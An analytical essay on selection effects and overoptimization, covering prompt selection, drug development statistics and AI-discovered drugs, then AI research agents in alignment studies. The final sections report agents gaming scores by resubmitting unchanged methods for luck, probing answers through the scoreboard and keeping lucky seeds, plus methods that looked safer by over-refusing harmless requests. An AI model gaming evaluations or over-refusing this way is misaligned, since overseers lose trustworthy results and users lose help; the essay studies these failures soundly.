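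Xu and colleagues tested SIREN on prompts for 11 language models. On mathematics questions, with prompts found by random search, the highest score on the shortlist averaged 3.06 points above the reference value, while SIREN's estimate averaged 0.01 points below it. This comparison favours SIREN because the reference value is the expected result of SIREN's own weighting rule. With the settings used, that rule gives a weight of 52.5% to a candidate with 40% accuracy and 47.5% to one with 30%. The reference value is therefore close to a plain average of the shortlist, and should be lower than the best candidate's accuracy even without a winner's curse.

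When Xu and colleagues compared each method's estimates with the quantity it was meant to estimate, the average errors were almost equal, at 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN. The experiments therefore give little reason to think that SIREN's estimates are more accurate. Its margins of error may be better, because it accounts for uncertainty about which candidate to choose. In simulations with nearly tied candidates, its intervals contained the correct value 93.7% to 96.0% of the time. That rate fell as low as 89.8% when the method picked a single winner in each split instead of using weights.

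SIREN's guarantees apply only to a frozen shortlist. If the developer uses its estimates to write new candidates, the questions are no longer fresh, and the developer needs new questions or a gate designed for reuse.

### When testing capacity is limited

If the number of candidates grows faster than testing capacity, a laboratory can let candidates wait, reject more of them at the screen, or test each one less thoroughly. Rejecting more makes the outcome depend more on the screen's errors, and testing less thoroughly makes the later test results noisier.

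Suppose a laboratory can run a later test 10,000 times and divides the runs equally among the candidates. The test would have a predictive validity of 0.8 without noise, and its reliability is 0.9 with 100 runs per candidate. The normal model then gives the following results.

| Candidates | Runs per candidate | Test's predictive validity | Winner's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.76 | 1.9 |
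| 250 | 40 | 0.71 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.9 |

Testing more candidates helps slightly at first, but the loss of accuracy soon outweighs the benefit of a wider choice. The winner among 10,000 candidates is worth less than half as much as the winner among 250.

Clinical trials are especially hard to expand. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* points out that companies must recruit patients and follow them long enough for side effects to appear. According to Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers*, the number of drugs in development has doubled, while US approvals have stayed at several dozen a year, with 50 in 2024. A shortage of trial capacity could explain this, but so could weaker candidates or the years a new drug takes to reach approval.

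Bruce Booth, an early-stage biotechnology investor, argued in October 2026 that an abundance of AI-designed drugs will lower the industry's productivity for three to five years before it improves (summarized in Pearlman 2026, *The Power of the Gatekeeper*). In his view, AI lets small teams design molecules that only large companies could design before, but it works best on familiar biology, so many teams pursue the same targets. Booth counts more than 100 drug programmes worldwide for each of the eight most popular targets. He expects shortages of toxicology and manufacturing capacity, competition for trial patients, and many similar drugs that fail to beat existing treatments. Patients may still benefit if the best of these drugs succeed, but investors' overall returns would suffer.

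Pearlman agrees that more candidates will cause a pile-up, but he thinks biology is the main obstacle. Only trials in people show whether acting on a target helps patients, and in his view AI has barely changed that. Spreading the programmes over more targets would therefore not remove the bottleneck. He also doubts part of Booth's historical comparison. Booth cites a 2001 forecast that the human genome would flood companies with unvalidated targets and raise failure rates. Pearlman replies that the genome only suggested where to look, and that companies pursuing targets without validation were gambling. Both men offer informed opinions about the future, and neither provides measurements of how extra candidates affect the quality of trials.

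Crowding also brings back the problem of false passes. Suppose 100 companies each test a drug against a target that turns out to be irrelevant to the disease, and each useless drug has a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding in a trial. If one successful trial is enough, the chance that at least one drug passes is 99%. If each drug needs two independent successes, the chance is 22%. A company that looks only at its own trial would have no reason to correct for the other 99. Under the FDA's new default of one main trial, the confirmatory evidence would have to exclude as many useless drugs as a second trial would.

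## What drug development shows

Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years, falling nearly a hundredfold overall. The researcher Jack Scannell named this trend *Eroom's law*. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, and Moore's law describes the rapid growth in the power of computer chips.

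Early-stage drug research became far more efficient in the same decades. Scannell and Bosley cite an estimate that new chemical methods let each chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules per year by the end of the 1990s. Testing a library of molecules against a protein has become about ten times cheaper since the mid-1990s. DNA sequencing, which helps researchers find new targets, is more than a billion times faster than in the 1970s. If a shortage of candidates had been holding drug discovery back, these gains should have made new drugs cheaper to develop.

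Larger trials or stricter safety rules can raise the cost of an approved drug even if the quality of candidates stays the same. But failed drugs account for most of the cost, and Scannell and Bosley note that recent candidates are more likely to fail in trials than those of the 1970s. The candidates have become worse, the trials have become harder to pass, or both.

### Why productivity fell

Scannell and Bosley think that the best laboratory and animal models became unnecessary because they worked. If a model predicts well what will happen in patients, companies use it to find good drugs, which reduces the need for more drugs of that kind. Researchers move on to diseases whose models predict poorly and keep using those models because they have nothing better. *The predictive validity crisis* (Scannell and Singh, 2025) gives infections, high blood pressure and excess stomach acid as examples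 of conditions that have good models, and Alzheimer's disease, cancer and many psychiatric conditions as examples of those that have poor ones.

Suppose that the models for three diseases have predictive validities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, an average of 0.5. Once companies have solved the first disease, the average for the other two is 0.35, even though neither model has become worse. Since a loss of 0.1 can cancel a tenfold gain in throughput, this 0.15 decline could offset much of the progress in screening.

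Changes in regulation and ethics offer another explanation. Scannell and Singh point out that researchers in the 1950s and 1960s could quickly move from the laboratory to testing in patients. They discovered every major class of antidepressants by giving compounds to people and observing the effects. This was slower than modern screening, but a compound's effects in some people are an excellent guide to its effects in others. Stricter rules protected patients from dangerous experiments but also made companies rely longer on laboratory and animal models before testing in humans. The same rules raised the cost of each trial, so they could have lowered productivity even if the models had been good.

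A popular rival explanation is that earlier researchers found the easy drugs first, the "low-hanging fruit". Scannell and Bosley object that people who say this rarely explain what made those drugs easy to find, and may underestimate how hard they were to find at the time. The argument is also circular if the only evidence that the remaining drugs are harder to find is that companies find fewer of them.

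New drugs also have to compete with old ones, which Scannell and Bosley call the "better than the Beatles" problem. New songs would struggle if they had to be better than the Beatles and the old records were still cheap. Scannell and Bosley argue that existing drugs reduce the value of a new molecule without making it harder to discover. But a higher standard makes good candidates rarer. In the normal model with r = 0.5 and one candidate in 10,000 passing the screen, 34% of those that pass are good if "good" means the top 1% of the pool. If competition raises the standard to the top 0.1%, the figure falls to 10% with the same screen. Rising standards could therefore explain part of the decline even if predictive validity had not fallen.

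Nobody has measured how the average validity of disease models changed over these sixty years, and Scannell and Bosley present their explanation as a hypothesis. They also connect it to the large number of published laboratory findings that other researchers cannot reproduce. In their simulation, the output of each laboratory model combines a signal that also appears in patients, a signal specific to the model, and random noise. Models with a strong patient signal tend to be both more valid and more repeatable, so retiring them lowers the average of both. The irreproducible findings fit the hypothesis, but small samples and careless statistics could also explain them.

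Drug approvals began to rise around 2012. Scannell and Bosley attribute this to better models for some cancers and for rare diseases with simple genetic causes, where molecular tests can identify the patients a drug should help. Their hypothesis predicts improvement in those areas, but they published it after the rise had begun. In 2025, 79 new active substances reached patients worldwide, according to *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026), which summarizes a report by the health data company IQVIA. But success rates across the industry held steady, and development took as long as at any time in the past decade. More approvals do not necessarily mean more drugs per dollar, because spending may also have risen.

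The long decline shows that cheap screening did not ensure cheap drugs. It is weaker evidence that cheap screening made later tests less accurate, because diseases, regulations and competing treatments changed at the same time.

### Success rates by phase

Historically, about 40% to 65% of drugs have passed phase I and 30% to 40% phase II, according to *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development*. Multiplying these ranges gives a 12% to 26% chance of passing both. Santoro (2026) reports that about 5% to 10% of drugs entering trials reach the market, which implies that roughly half or more of those that pass phase II fail later.

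*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that success in phase I depends mainly on the molecule, while success in phase II depends on whether the target matters in the disease. But a drug aimed at the right target can still fail in phase II because too little of it reaches the diseased tissue, or because the company designed the trial badly. Companies also stop developing drugs for commercial reasons, and overall success rates usually do not separate these decisions from scientific failures.

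### AI-discovered drugs

The best-known figures on AI-discovered drugs come from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024), which examined the pipelines of biotechnology companies founded around AI. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, the sample contained 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015, drawn from a search of more than 100 companies. It included molecules and vaccines that AI had helped discover, old drugs for which AI had suggested new uses, and drugs aimed at targets that AI had identified.

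IQVIA's 2026 report makes a closer comparison between drug programmes that used AI and those that did not, all at small, emerging companies over the most recent three years. Roland calls the AI group's advantage in phase I substantial but does not give the other group's success rate.

| Analysis | AI drugs in phase I | AI drugs in phase II | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayatunga and colleagues, to December 2023 | 21 of 24 (88%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | Historical rates of about 40–65% in phase I and 30–40% in phase II |
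| IQVIA, latest three years | 75% | About the same as the comparison group | Programmes without AI at similar companies |

IQVIA found too few AI programmes in phase III to analyse. Its phase I and II sample was also small because it included only programmes whose use of AI it could verify.

Jayatunga and colleagues' success rates cover only compounds that had finished the phase, so they leave out most of the 75. They seem to count a drug as a failure even if the company dropped it for business reasons, which happened often in phase I and several times in phase II. If three of the six phase II failures were business decisions, for example, excluding them would raise the success rate from 40% to 57%. Historical rates would need the same adjustment to be comparable. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies use the label "AI-discovered"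 in different ways, and that many of the results came from the companies themselves.

Even simple counts of AI-discovered drugs depend on definitions. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a consultancy's survey, cites a conference analysis of 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies. Of these drugs, 60 had completed phase I and eight had completed phase II. Jayatunga and colleagues counted ten that had completed phase II by the end of 2023, so the two analyses must have included different drugs or defined completion differently.

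The most advanced recent result is for zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from Takeda. Nimbus Therapeutics originally developed it using Schrödinger's software, which combines physical simulation with machine learning, so people disagree about whether to call it AI-discovered. In a phase III trial, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib, an existing drug with the same target. In *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (2026), Stein Gold, who led the trial, attributes the difference to zasocitinib's greater selectivity and longer-lasting effect. The FDA should decide on approval in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Because deucravacitinib had already shown that blocking this target treats psoriasis, zasocitinib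 is good evidence that computers can help design a better molecule, but not that they can find the right target.

Rentosertib is a stronger test of AI's ability to choose targets. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the target and the molecule for this drug, which treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Redefining drug discovery* describes an early phase II trial with 71 patients at 21 sites in China, in which patients tolerated the drug well and higher doses had larger effects. According to IntuitionLabs, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks on the drug and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. This result is promising, but the trial was small and short, and lung capacity is an indirect measure of how long patients will live. Insilico has registered a phase III trial that will treat about 320 patients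 for a year.

Other AI drugs have failed in different ways:

- BenevolentAI's eczema treatment BEN-2293 met its safety goal in a trial with 91 adults but did not sufficiently reduce itching or inflammation.
- Recursion's REC-994, for malformed blood vessels in the brain, initially looked promising. Lesions shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose, compared with 28% on placebo. Recursion dropped the drug in 2025 after this apparent benefit failed to hold, according to Santoro.
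- Verge Genomics' VRG50635, for the nerve disease ALS, did not get beyond an early trial, as Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports. A marker of nerve damage in patients' blood rose when it should have fallen.
- Schrödinger stopped its cancer drug SGR-2921 after two treatment-related deaths in phase I, so computational design does not guarantee a safe molecule.
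- Exscientia's DSP-1181, often called the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, ended after phase I despite what *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* describes as a favourable safety profile.

Exscientia ended another programme after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of that type had little effect, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*. Some records count such a decision as a business choice, while others count it as a scientific failure. As of July 2026, IntuitionLabs had found no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval, though the FDA does not record whether a company used AI to discover a drug.

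### Did phase II expose overoptimized molecules?

A high success rate in phase I and an ordinary one in phase II might suggest that AI companies optimized their molecules for early tests and that the problem appeared in phase II. Scannell and Singh offer some support for this, saying that some early AI companies produced false positives faster because they chose laboratory models that suited machine learning but represented human disease poorly.

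If AI only helped ineffective drugs get through phase I, however, the phase II success rate should fall. Suppose 100 conventional drugs enter phase I, 50 pass, and 35% of those pass phase II, which leaves 17.5 on average. Then suppose AI raises the number passing phase I to 87.5 without making any more drugs effective. The same 17.5 drugs would pass phase II, so the phase II success rate would fall to 20%. Jayatunga and colleagues found a rate twice as high, and IQVIA found no difference between the AI drugs and the comparison group. Roland uses the same reasoning to argue that AI is not simply sending more drugs on to fail later.

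Ten drugs are too few to settle this. At least four of ten would succeed about 12% of the time if the true phase II success rate were 20%, and four or fewer would succeed about 17% of the time if it were 60%. With four successes among ten drugs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 12% to 74%. Researchers would need about 180 drugs that had completed phase II to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30%. The evidence for better results in phase I is stronger. There, 21 of 24 drugs succeeded, which gives an interval of 68% to 97%, and the lower end is just above the historical range.

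A simpler explanation is that AI is better at predicting whether a molecule will make a suitable drug than whether it will treat a disease. Drug-likeness depends on well-tested chemistry that researchers understand fairly well, whereas efficacy depends on much less familiar biology. If AI improves the molecule but not the choice of target, the whole pipeline could improve a lot without any change in the phase II success rate. For example, if phase I success rose to 87.5% while phase II success stayed at 35%, about 31 of every 100 drugs would pass both phases, instead of 17.5. Santoro cites a similar calculation in which the chance that a drug reaches the market rises from 5–10% to 9–18%, assuming that phase III success doesn't change.

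The choice of targets makes the comparison harder. Jayatunga, Xie and colleagues found in an earlier paper, *AI in small-molecule drug discovery*, that AI companies often worked on well-established classes of targets, such as enzymes. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an argument by Andreas Bender and colleagues that safety problems are less likely in such familiar biology. If so, AI companies might do well in phase I because of their targets rather than their molecules. Levin mentions at least three drugs with novel targets that all passed phase I, in a ChatGPT-assisted summary of *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* But even if each drug had only a 50% chance of passing, three drugs would all pass one time in eight.

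Familiar targets should also help in phase II, because researchers often have evidence that acting on them benefits patients. AI drugs with familiar targets should therefore do better than average, so an average phase II success rate could hide a decline. But conventional companies also favour familiar targets. *AI in Drug R&D* (Shaywitz, 2026) cites figures from Daphne Koller, the founder of the AI drug company insitro, showing that 37 targets accounted for about a quarter of the drug-target pairs in the 2024 pipeline. A fair test would compare AI and conventional drugs for the same targets and diseases. About half of the AI drugs in phases I and II were for cancer, so comparing them with all drugs could mislead even if the targets were equally familiar.

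On present evidence, the difference between chemistry and disease biology explains the results better than overoptimization does. Some AI companies may still have optimized their drugs against poor laboratory tests, but the combined success rates do not show that this made the drugs worse.

### Where better predictions would help most

In an August 2026 article in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, Bender and colleagues call AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited" (quoted in Primack and Rychlewski, 2026, *AI is not yet driving drug development*). Shaywitz, a co-author of the article, says the team modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success rates at different stages of development and found that better clinical success, especially around phase II, had the greatest effect. Much AI research still concentrates on finding molecules that bind to a target, where data are plentiful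 and results come quickly.

Sertkaya and colleagues' estimates of the cost of each stage show why phase II matters so much. Suppose that 50% of drugs pass phase I, 35% of those pass phase II, and half of those reach the market, with one nonclinical programme for each drug that enters trials. An approved drug then costs about $517 million, including the cost of failures. Raising phase I success to 87.5% would reduce this to about $425 million. Raising phase II success to 48% would save as much, because the company would need fewer phase II trials for each approved drug, as well as fewer nonclinical programmes and phase I trials.

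AI can produce many more molecules that bind to a target without improving their odds in the later steps of drug development. A drug must also reach the right tissue, avoid dangerous side effects and help patients. Shaywitz notes that public databases contain more than a million molecules known to affect biological targets, but only thousands of drugs have reached the market.

Shaywitz also distinguishes a model's accuracy from its usefulness in a particular decision. Of two models with nearly the same overall score, one may be better at finding the few compounds worth developing, and the other at rejecting compounds with serious flaws. A company that picks the model with the higher overall score could therefore choose the wrong one for its purpose. Better data will not help much if they measure something with little connection to patients.

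### What late failures mean

When an ineffective drug fails in phase II or III, the trial has worked as intended, but at high cost. Better screens could reduce that cost even if later trials identified every ineffective drug that the screens had passed.

A high failure rate does not show that later trials catch every mistake. Suppose 35 of 100 drugs pass phase II. If 35 were effective and the trials made no errors, every drug that passed would work. But if only 20 were effective, the trials might pass 16 of those and 19 ineffective drugs. The failure rate would be 65% in both cases, but in the second, fewer than half of the drugs that passed would work.

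In Scannell and Bosley's model, candidates go through several tests in a row, and the best tenth count as good. A series of tests that rejects more candidates can still leave a higher share of bad ones among those that pass. If four tests correlate at 0.9 with true value and with one another, about 5% of candidates pass all four, and 9% of those are bad. If all the correlations are 0.3, only about 0.3% pass, but 52% of those are bad. The weaker tests reject many more candidates, including most of the good ones, because their results differ more from one another.

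Phase III failures are better evidence that some ineffective drugs pass phase II, because the drugs that fail in phase III had already passed it. They don't give an exact error rate, because phase III often sets a harder standard. A drug with a real effect can pass phase II and then fail phase III because the effect is too small or an existing treatment works better.

### Heart drugs that raised deaths

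Some errors can go undetected through all the usual tests and reach ordinary medical practice. Doctors had long known that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Damaged heart tissue could produce abnormal electrical signals, and it seemed plausible that these might trigger a fatal rhythm. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats well and were already on the market when researchers began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out whether they also prevented deaths.

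Moskowitz's *The Immortal Killifish Problem* describes how the trial enrolled only patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs could suppress. If suppressing the beats saved lives, these patients should have been especially likely to benefit. After an average of ten months, 43 patients taking one of the drugs had died from abnormal heart rhythms, compared with 16 in a placebo group of similar size. The researchers stopped the treatment early.

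Extra heartbeats were a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that doctors use in place of an outcome such as death because it is easier or quicker to observe. They did predict deaths among untreated patients. But the drugs reduced the extra beats without removing whatever made these patients vulnerable, and caused fatal rhythms that a count of extra beats did not predict. The correlation seen in untreated patients stopped being a good guide once doctors chose treatments to change the surrogate. A more accurate heartbeat monitor, or a second trial that also counted extra beats, would have made the drugs look even more reliably beneficial. The researchers discovered the harm because they included a placebo group and counted deaths.

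## What AI research agents show

An AI research agent can often test an idea within hours, whereas a drug company may wait years to learn whether a promising molecule helps patients. Researchers can therefore follow an agent's candidates from the screen through several later tests in a few days. Two Anthropic studies from 2026 did this for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend.

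### A strong model with a weak teacher

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described the experiment that led Anthropic to suggest that a large volume of ideas might compensate for a lack of research taste. Agents looked for ways to train a strong language model using only the verdicts of a weaker, often mistaken one. The problem is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Both models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, and the agents tried to raise this score:

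performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy if trained on correct answers − teacher's accuracy).

A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means the teacher's mistakes did no harm. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.

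The 0.97 comes from questions that the agents never trained on, but the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned their test set into a validation set, which is used to choose between methods. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many random seeds, kept the luckiest version and built the next generation on it. Agents also worked out correct answers by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. Capping submissions suppressed these tricks only when the cap was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

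The researchers then tested two of the agents' best methods on the new tasks of judging whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct. They could adjust a method's settings but not its design. The top method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, about double the human-tuned result. The runner-up scored 0.75 in mathematics but worsened results in coding, where it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were poor. The top method's 0.94 on a different task makes it unlikely that luck produced most of the 0.97. Its lower score in coding suggests that a sound method can still depend on the data and models it was developed with.

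Anthropic also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The score rose by half a point, within the margin of error. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 0.78 of the gap, so the trial provides little evidence about the method that reached 0.97. They suspect that their way of eliciting the large model's own judgements was too crude for the method to use them. One trial of one method is not enough to tell whether the agents' ideas work at that scale.

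The mathematics and coding tasks also show how a test with new questions can share a screen's errors. Agents working directly on these tasks noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right. In coding, they learned to group solutions by the AI model that had written them, and some groups contained more correct solutions than others. Neither trick involves learning from a weak teacher. Wen and colleagues had set aside harder problems to catch methods that worked only on familiar ones, but methods that used these patterns also passed, because the harder problems contained the same patterns. The researchers had not predicted either trick, and they ran the main search on the chat task because it was harder to exploit.

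Without different starting directions, the nine agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, so the effective number of candidates was much smaller than the actual number, as with near-duplicate prompts. Their best score was a little under three times the human score, compared with more than four times when they started in different directions.

### One benchmark or several

Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a broader study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in August 2026. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, *jailbreaks* (tricks that get a model to comply with harmful requests) and *prompt injection* (instructions hidden in material that a model is processing). Training a model with each proposed method took about 30 minutes, and a team could work for up to 48 hours.

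The agents' score used three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, for each behaviour. On each one, the researchers measured the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method closed:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

The combined score is the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third would therefore score zero. The winning methods' combined scores ranged from 26% for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, to 96% for reward hacking.

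To test whether using several benchmarks mattered, Chen and colleagues scored one team on a single prompt-injection benchmark. The team's winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. The method closed −11.9% and 2.0% of the gap on two other prompt-injection benchmarks that the team had not optimized for, making the model worse on the first and barely changing it on the second.

However, the same method closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, the study's held-out test for prompt injection. If the researchers had checked only that test, they would have concluded that the method worked on unfamiliar attacks. InjecAgent may resemble the benchmark the team optimized more than the other two do. A held-out test protects against overfitting to particular questions, but it can miss weaknesses it was not built to measure.

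Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale with jailbreaks. Three teams of eight agents each optimized a different benchmark. Together they proposed 1,188 methods and trained and scored 453 of them. The typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% or 79% of the gap, depending on the benchmark. When the researchers tested each team's winner on three other measures, one measure rose and two fell, and the average change was within 0.03 of zero. Chen and colleagues explain that this average could hide a trade-off between safety and helpfulness, because one of the three measures is the share of harmless requests that the model still answers.

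The main runs, which used three to five benchmarks each, did better. For all ten behaviours, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. If the methods had no effect, this would happen about once in a thousand studies. However, some of the held-out benchmarks were closely related to the ones the agents optimized. For power seeking, the held-out test was a set of unseen games from the same collection, and for privacy it was another part of the same benchmark. The single-benchmark team's winner had also passed its held-out test. The main evidence for using several benchmarks is therefore how badly the single-benchmark winners did elsewhere.

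The agents also outperformed 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, who proposed 30 ideas for seven of the behaviours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which biases it upwards.

Some agents tried to exploit that bias. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, and in 26 of these an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 cases reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

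### Does a higher score mean a safer model?

For a more independent test, Chen and colleagues used Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents scenarios and talks to the model for several turns. An AI judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. For each behaviour, the researchers took the top methods on the leaderboard and chose the one that did best on the held-out benchmark. The chosen methods made the models safer for almost every behaviour and conversation length. The auditor, the judge and the agents were all Claude models, so they may have shared some blind spots.

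For two behaviours, the researchers also audited methods from lower on the leaderboard.

| Method's position on the leaderboard | Deception audit | Prompt-injection audit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom (1st percentile) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The score clearly separated bad methods from decent ones but predicted little above the middle of the leaderboard. On deception, the winner did no better than the median method, and on prompt injection, nearly all the improvement came in the lower half of the leaderboard. The worst method on deception made the model more deceptive, even though it had slightly improved the combined benchmark score.

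Chen and colleagues offer three explanations. The benchmarks may provide no further useful information once a method satisfies them, or such small models may be unable to become much safer in 30 minutes of training. Returns may instead be diminishing steadily and only look flat on an ordinary scale. Four methods for each of two behaviours are too few to distinguish between these explanations. On deception, the 95% interval for the difference between the winner and the median method runs from about 0.7 points in the winner's favour to 1.1 points against it. This is compatible with a small further gain, a plateau or the start of the kind of decline seen in overoptimization curves.

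Another experiment in the study had similar results. The researchers repeated two searches with an added rule that an AI judge had to find each proposal sufficiently novel. On sycophancy, the winner under this rule closed 34% of the gap on the benchmarks, compared with 23% for the original winner, but it did worse in the audit and was barely safer than the untrained model. On power seeking, both winners closed 41%, but the one chosen under the novelty rule was far safer. The safer method did not have the higher benchmark score in either pair, though two pairs is a small sample.

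### Methods that press against a limit

A method can make a model safer by making it less useful, so the researchers also tested general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, with 200 or 300 questions for each. They rejected a method only if its 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. Chen and colleagues point out that this rule could reliably detect only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points.

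The rule is more lenient than it looks. With 200 questions and scores near 70%, two intervals stop overlapping only when the scores differ by about 13 points, whereas the usual two-sample test would detect a difference of 9 points.

Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within its margin of error. But if training had left this ability unchanged, the chance of all ten scores falling would have been less than 1%, so at least some of the losses are probably real. The gate can rule out a collapse, as Chen and colleagues put it, but it can't show that a model's abilities are intact.

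In two longer runs, twelve agents spent a week on each of two larger models (32 billion and 72 billion parameters). They optimized the models' scores on the Petri audit, which had been the final test in the main study and was now the screen, across ten kinds of behaviour at once. Because the easiest way to look safe is to refuse more requests, the researchers limited how often the models could refuse harmless requests.

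| Model | Best score within all limits | Highest score overall | Rejections | Rejections involving over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | 21.6 | 48.0 | 73 | 69 |
| 72 billion parameters | 38.7 | 54.4 | 90 | 84 |

On both models, every method that scored above the eventual winner exceeded the limit on refusals. The four highest-scoring methods on the larger model also made it worse at school arithmetic. Without these limits, models that looked safer partly because they were less helpful would have topped each leaderboard.

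The limits worked here because the researchers had foreseen the problem, but a side effect that nobody thought to measure has no limit. Even with the limits, both winners measured slightly above the allowed level of refusals and passed only because that level was within the margin of error. An agent that keeps the highest scorer within a limit will tend to end up right at that limit, where small measurement errors matter most.

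In another experiment, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After more than 50 attempts, its best method used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% is probably slightly too high because it is the top score from the search itself. Chen and colleagues limit the finding to the ten behaviours they measured, and they did not test whether improvements like these survive extensive further training on other tasks.

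### Fast programs that fail elsewhere

Agents that write computer programs face a more objective screen, since anyone can time a program and check its output. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, studied searches for faster *kernels*, small programs that run on a graphics chip. In each round, a language model revises the best kernel so far, using the task description and the latest test results. The tests run every version on a few problem sizes. A kernel can read the problem size, so it can behave differently on the tested sizes, although the instructions require code that works in general.

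As a safeguard, Gallego runs the final kernel only once on a held-out problem size. The study applied this check to 65 searches across two collections of tasks. *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026), the earlier paper on one of the collections, gives two examples of what the check caught. One kernel was 2.95 times as fast as the original on the sizes used in the search but only 0.23 times as fast on a larger one. Another gave wrong results when the problem's number of dimensions was not one used in the search.

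In both cases, a single easy-to-run test exposed an error that the search's own score could not show. However, testing at one held-out size catches only failures that occur at that size.

Kernels that work individually can also fail when combined. In *FastKernels* (2026), agents wrote larger modules as well as the smaller parts inside them. Of 71 modules that had been correct and faster than the production versions, 26 gave wrong results once their parts also came from agents. When agents instead wrote the pieces in sequence, so that each module had to work with the parts already in place, the number of successful modules rose from 45 to 80. Testing the pieces together thus caught errors when researchers did it at the end, and led to better modules when agents could optimize for it. It helped in both cases because a module that works with its actual parts is close to what users want.

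### Research ideas before and after the work

Most research ideas take much longer to test than a kernel. Reviewers often judge them from written proposals, and AI-written ideas have done well in such reviews. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether those judgements still held after the research was done. They randomly assigned each of 43 expert researchers an idea from either a human expert or a language model. The researchers carried out the projects, and reviewers rated the results on the same measures as the original ideas. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces how research projects develop, lists the changes in ratings.

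| Rating | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. Before the work began, reviewers rated the expected effectiveness of the AI ideas at 6.00 on average and that of the human ideas at 4.83. Afterwards, the averages were 4.13 and 4.78. The study shows that reviewers overrated the AI ideas on paper, but it doesn't show that the human ideas were better, because the final difference is not statistically significant when each idea counts once.

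The ideas were assigned at random, so better researchers could not have chosen the human ideas. Si and colleagues also ruled out that the researchers had changed the AI ideas more while carrying them out. Their explanation is that a reviewer of a proposal has to guess whether it will work, whereas a reviewer of a finished project can see the experimental results.

Selection may explain part of the fall. The AI system generated about 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament, while the human experts just wrote theirs. The AI ideas were therefore selected much more heavily for looking good on paper. If reviewers liked the same features as the AI ranker, they would overrate the winners regardless of how good language models are at generating ideas. Comparing the tournament's winners with a random sample of the AI ideas would show how much selection contributed.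 The AI ideas also came from a 2024 language model, and current models may do better.

### Research that has no score

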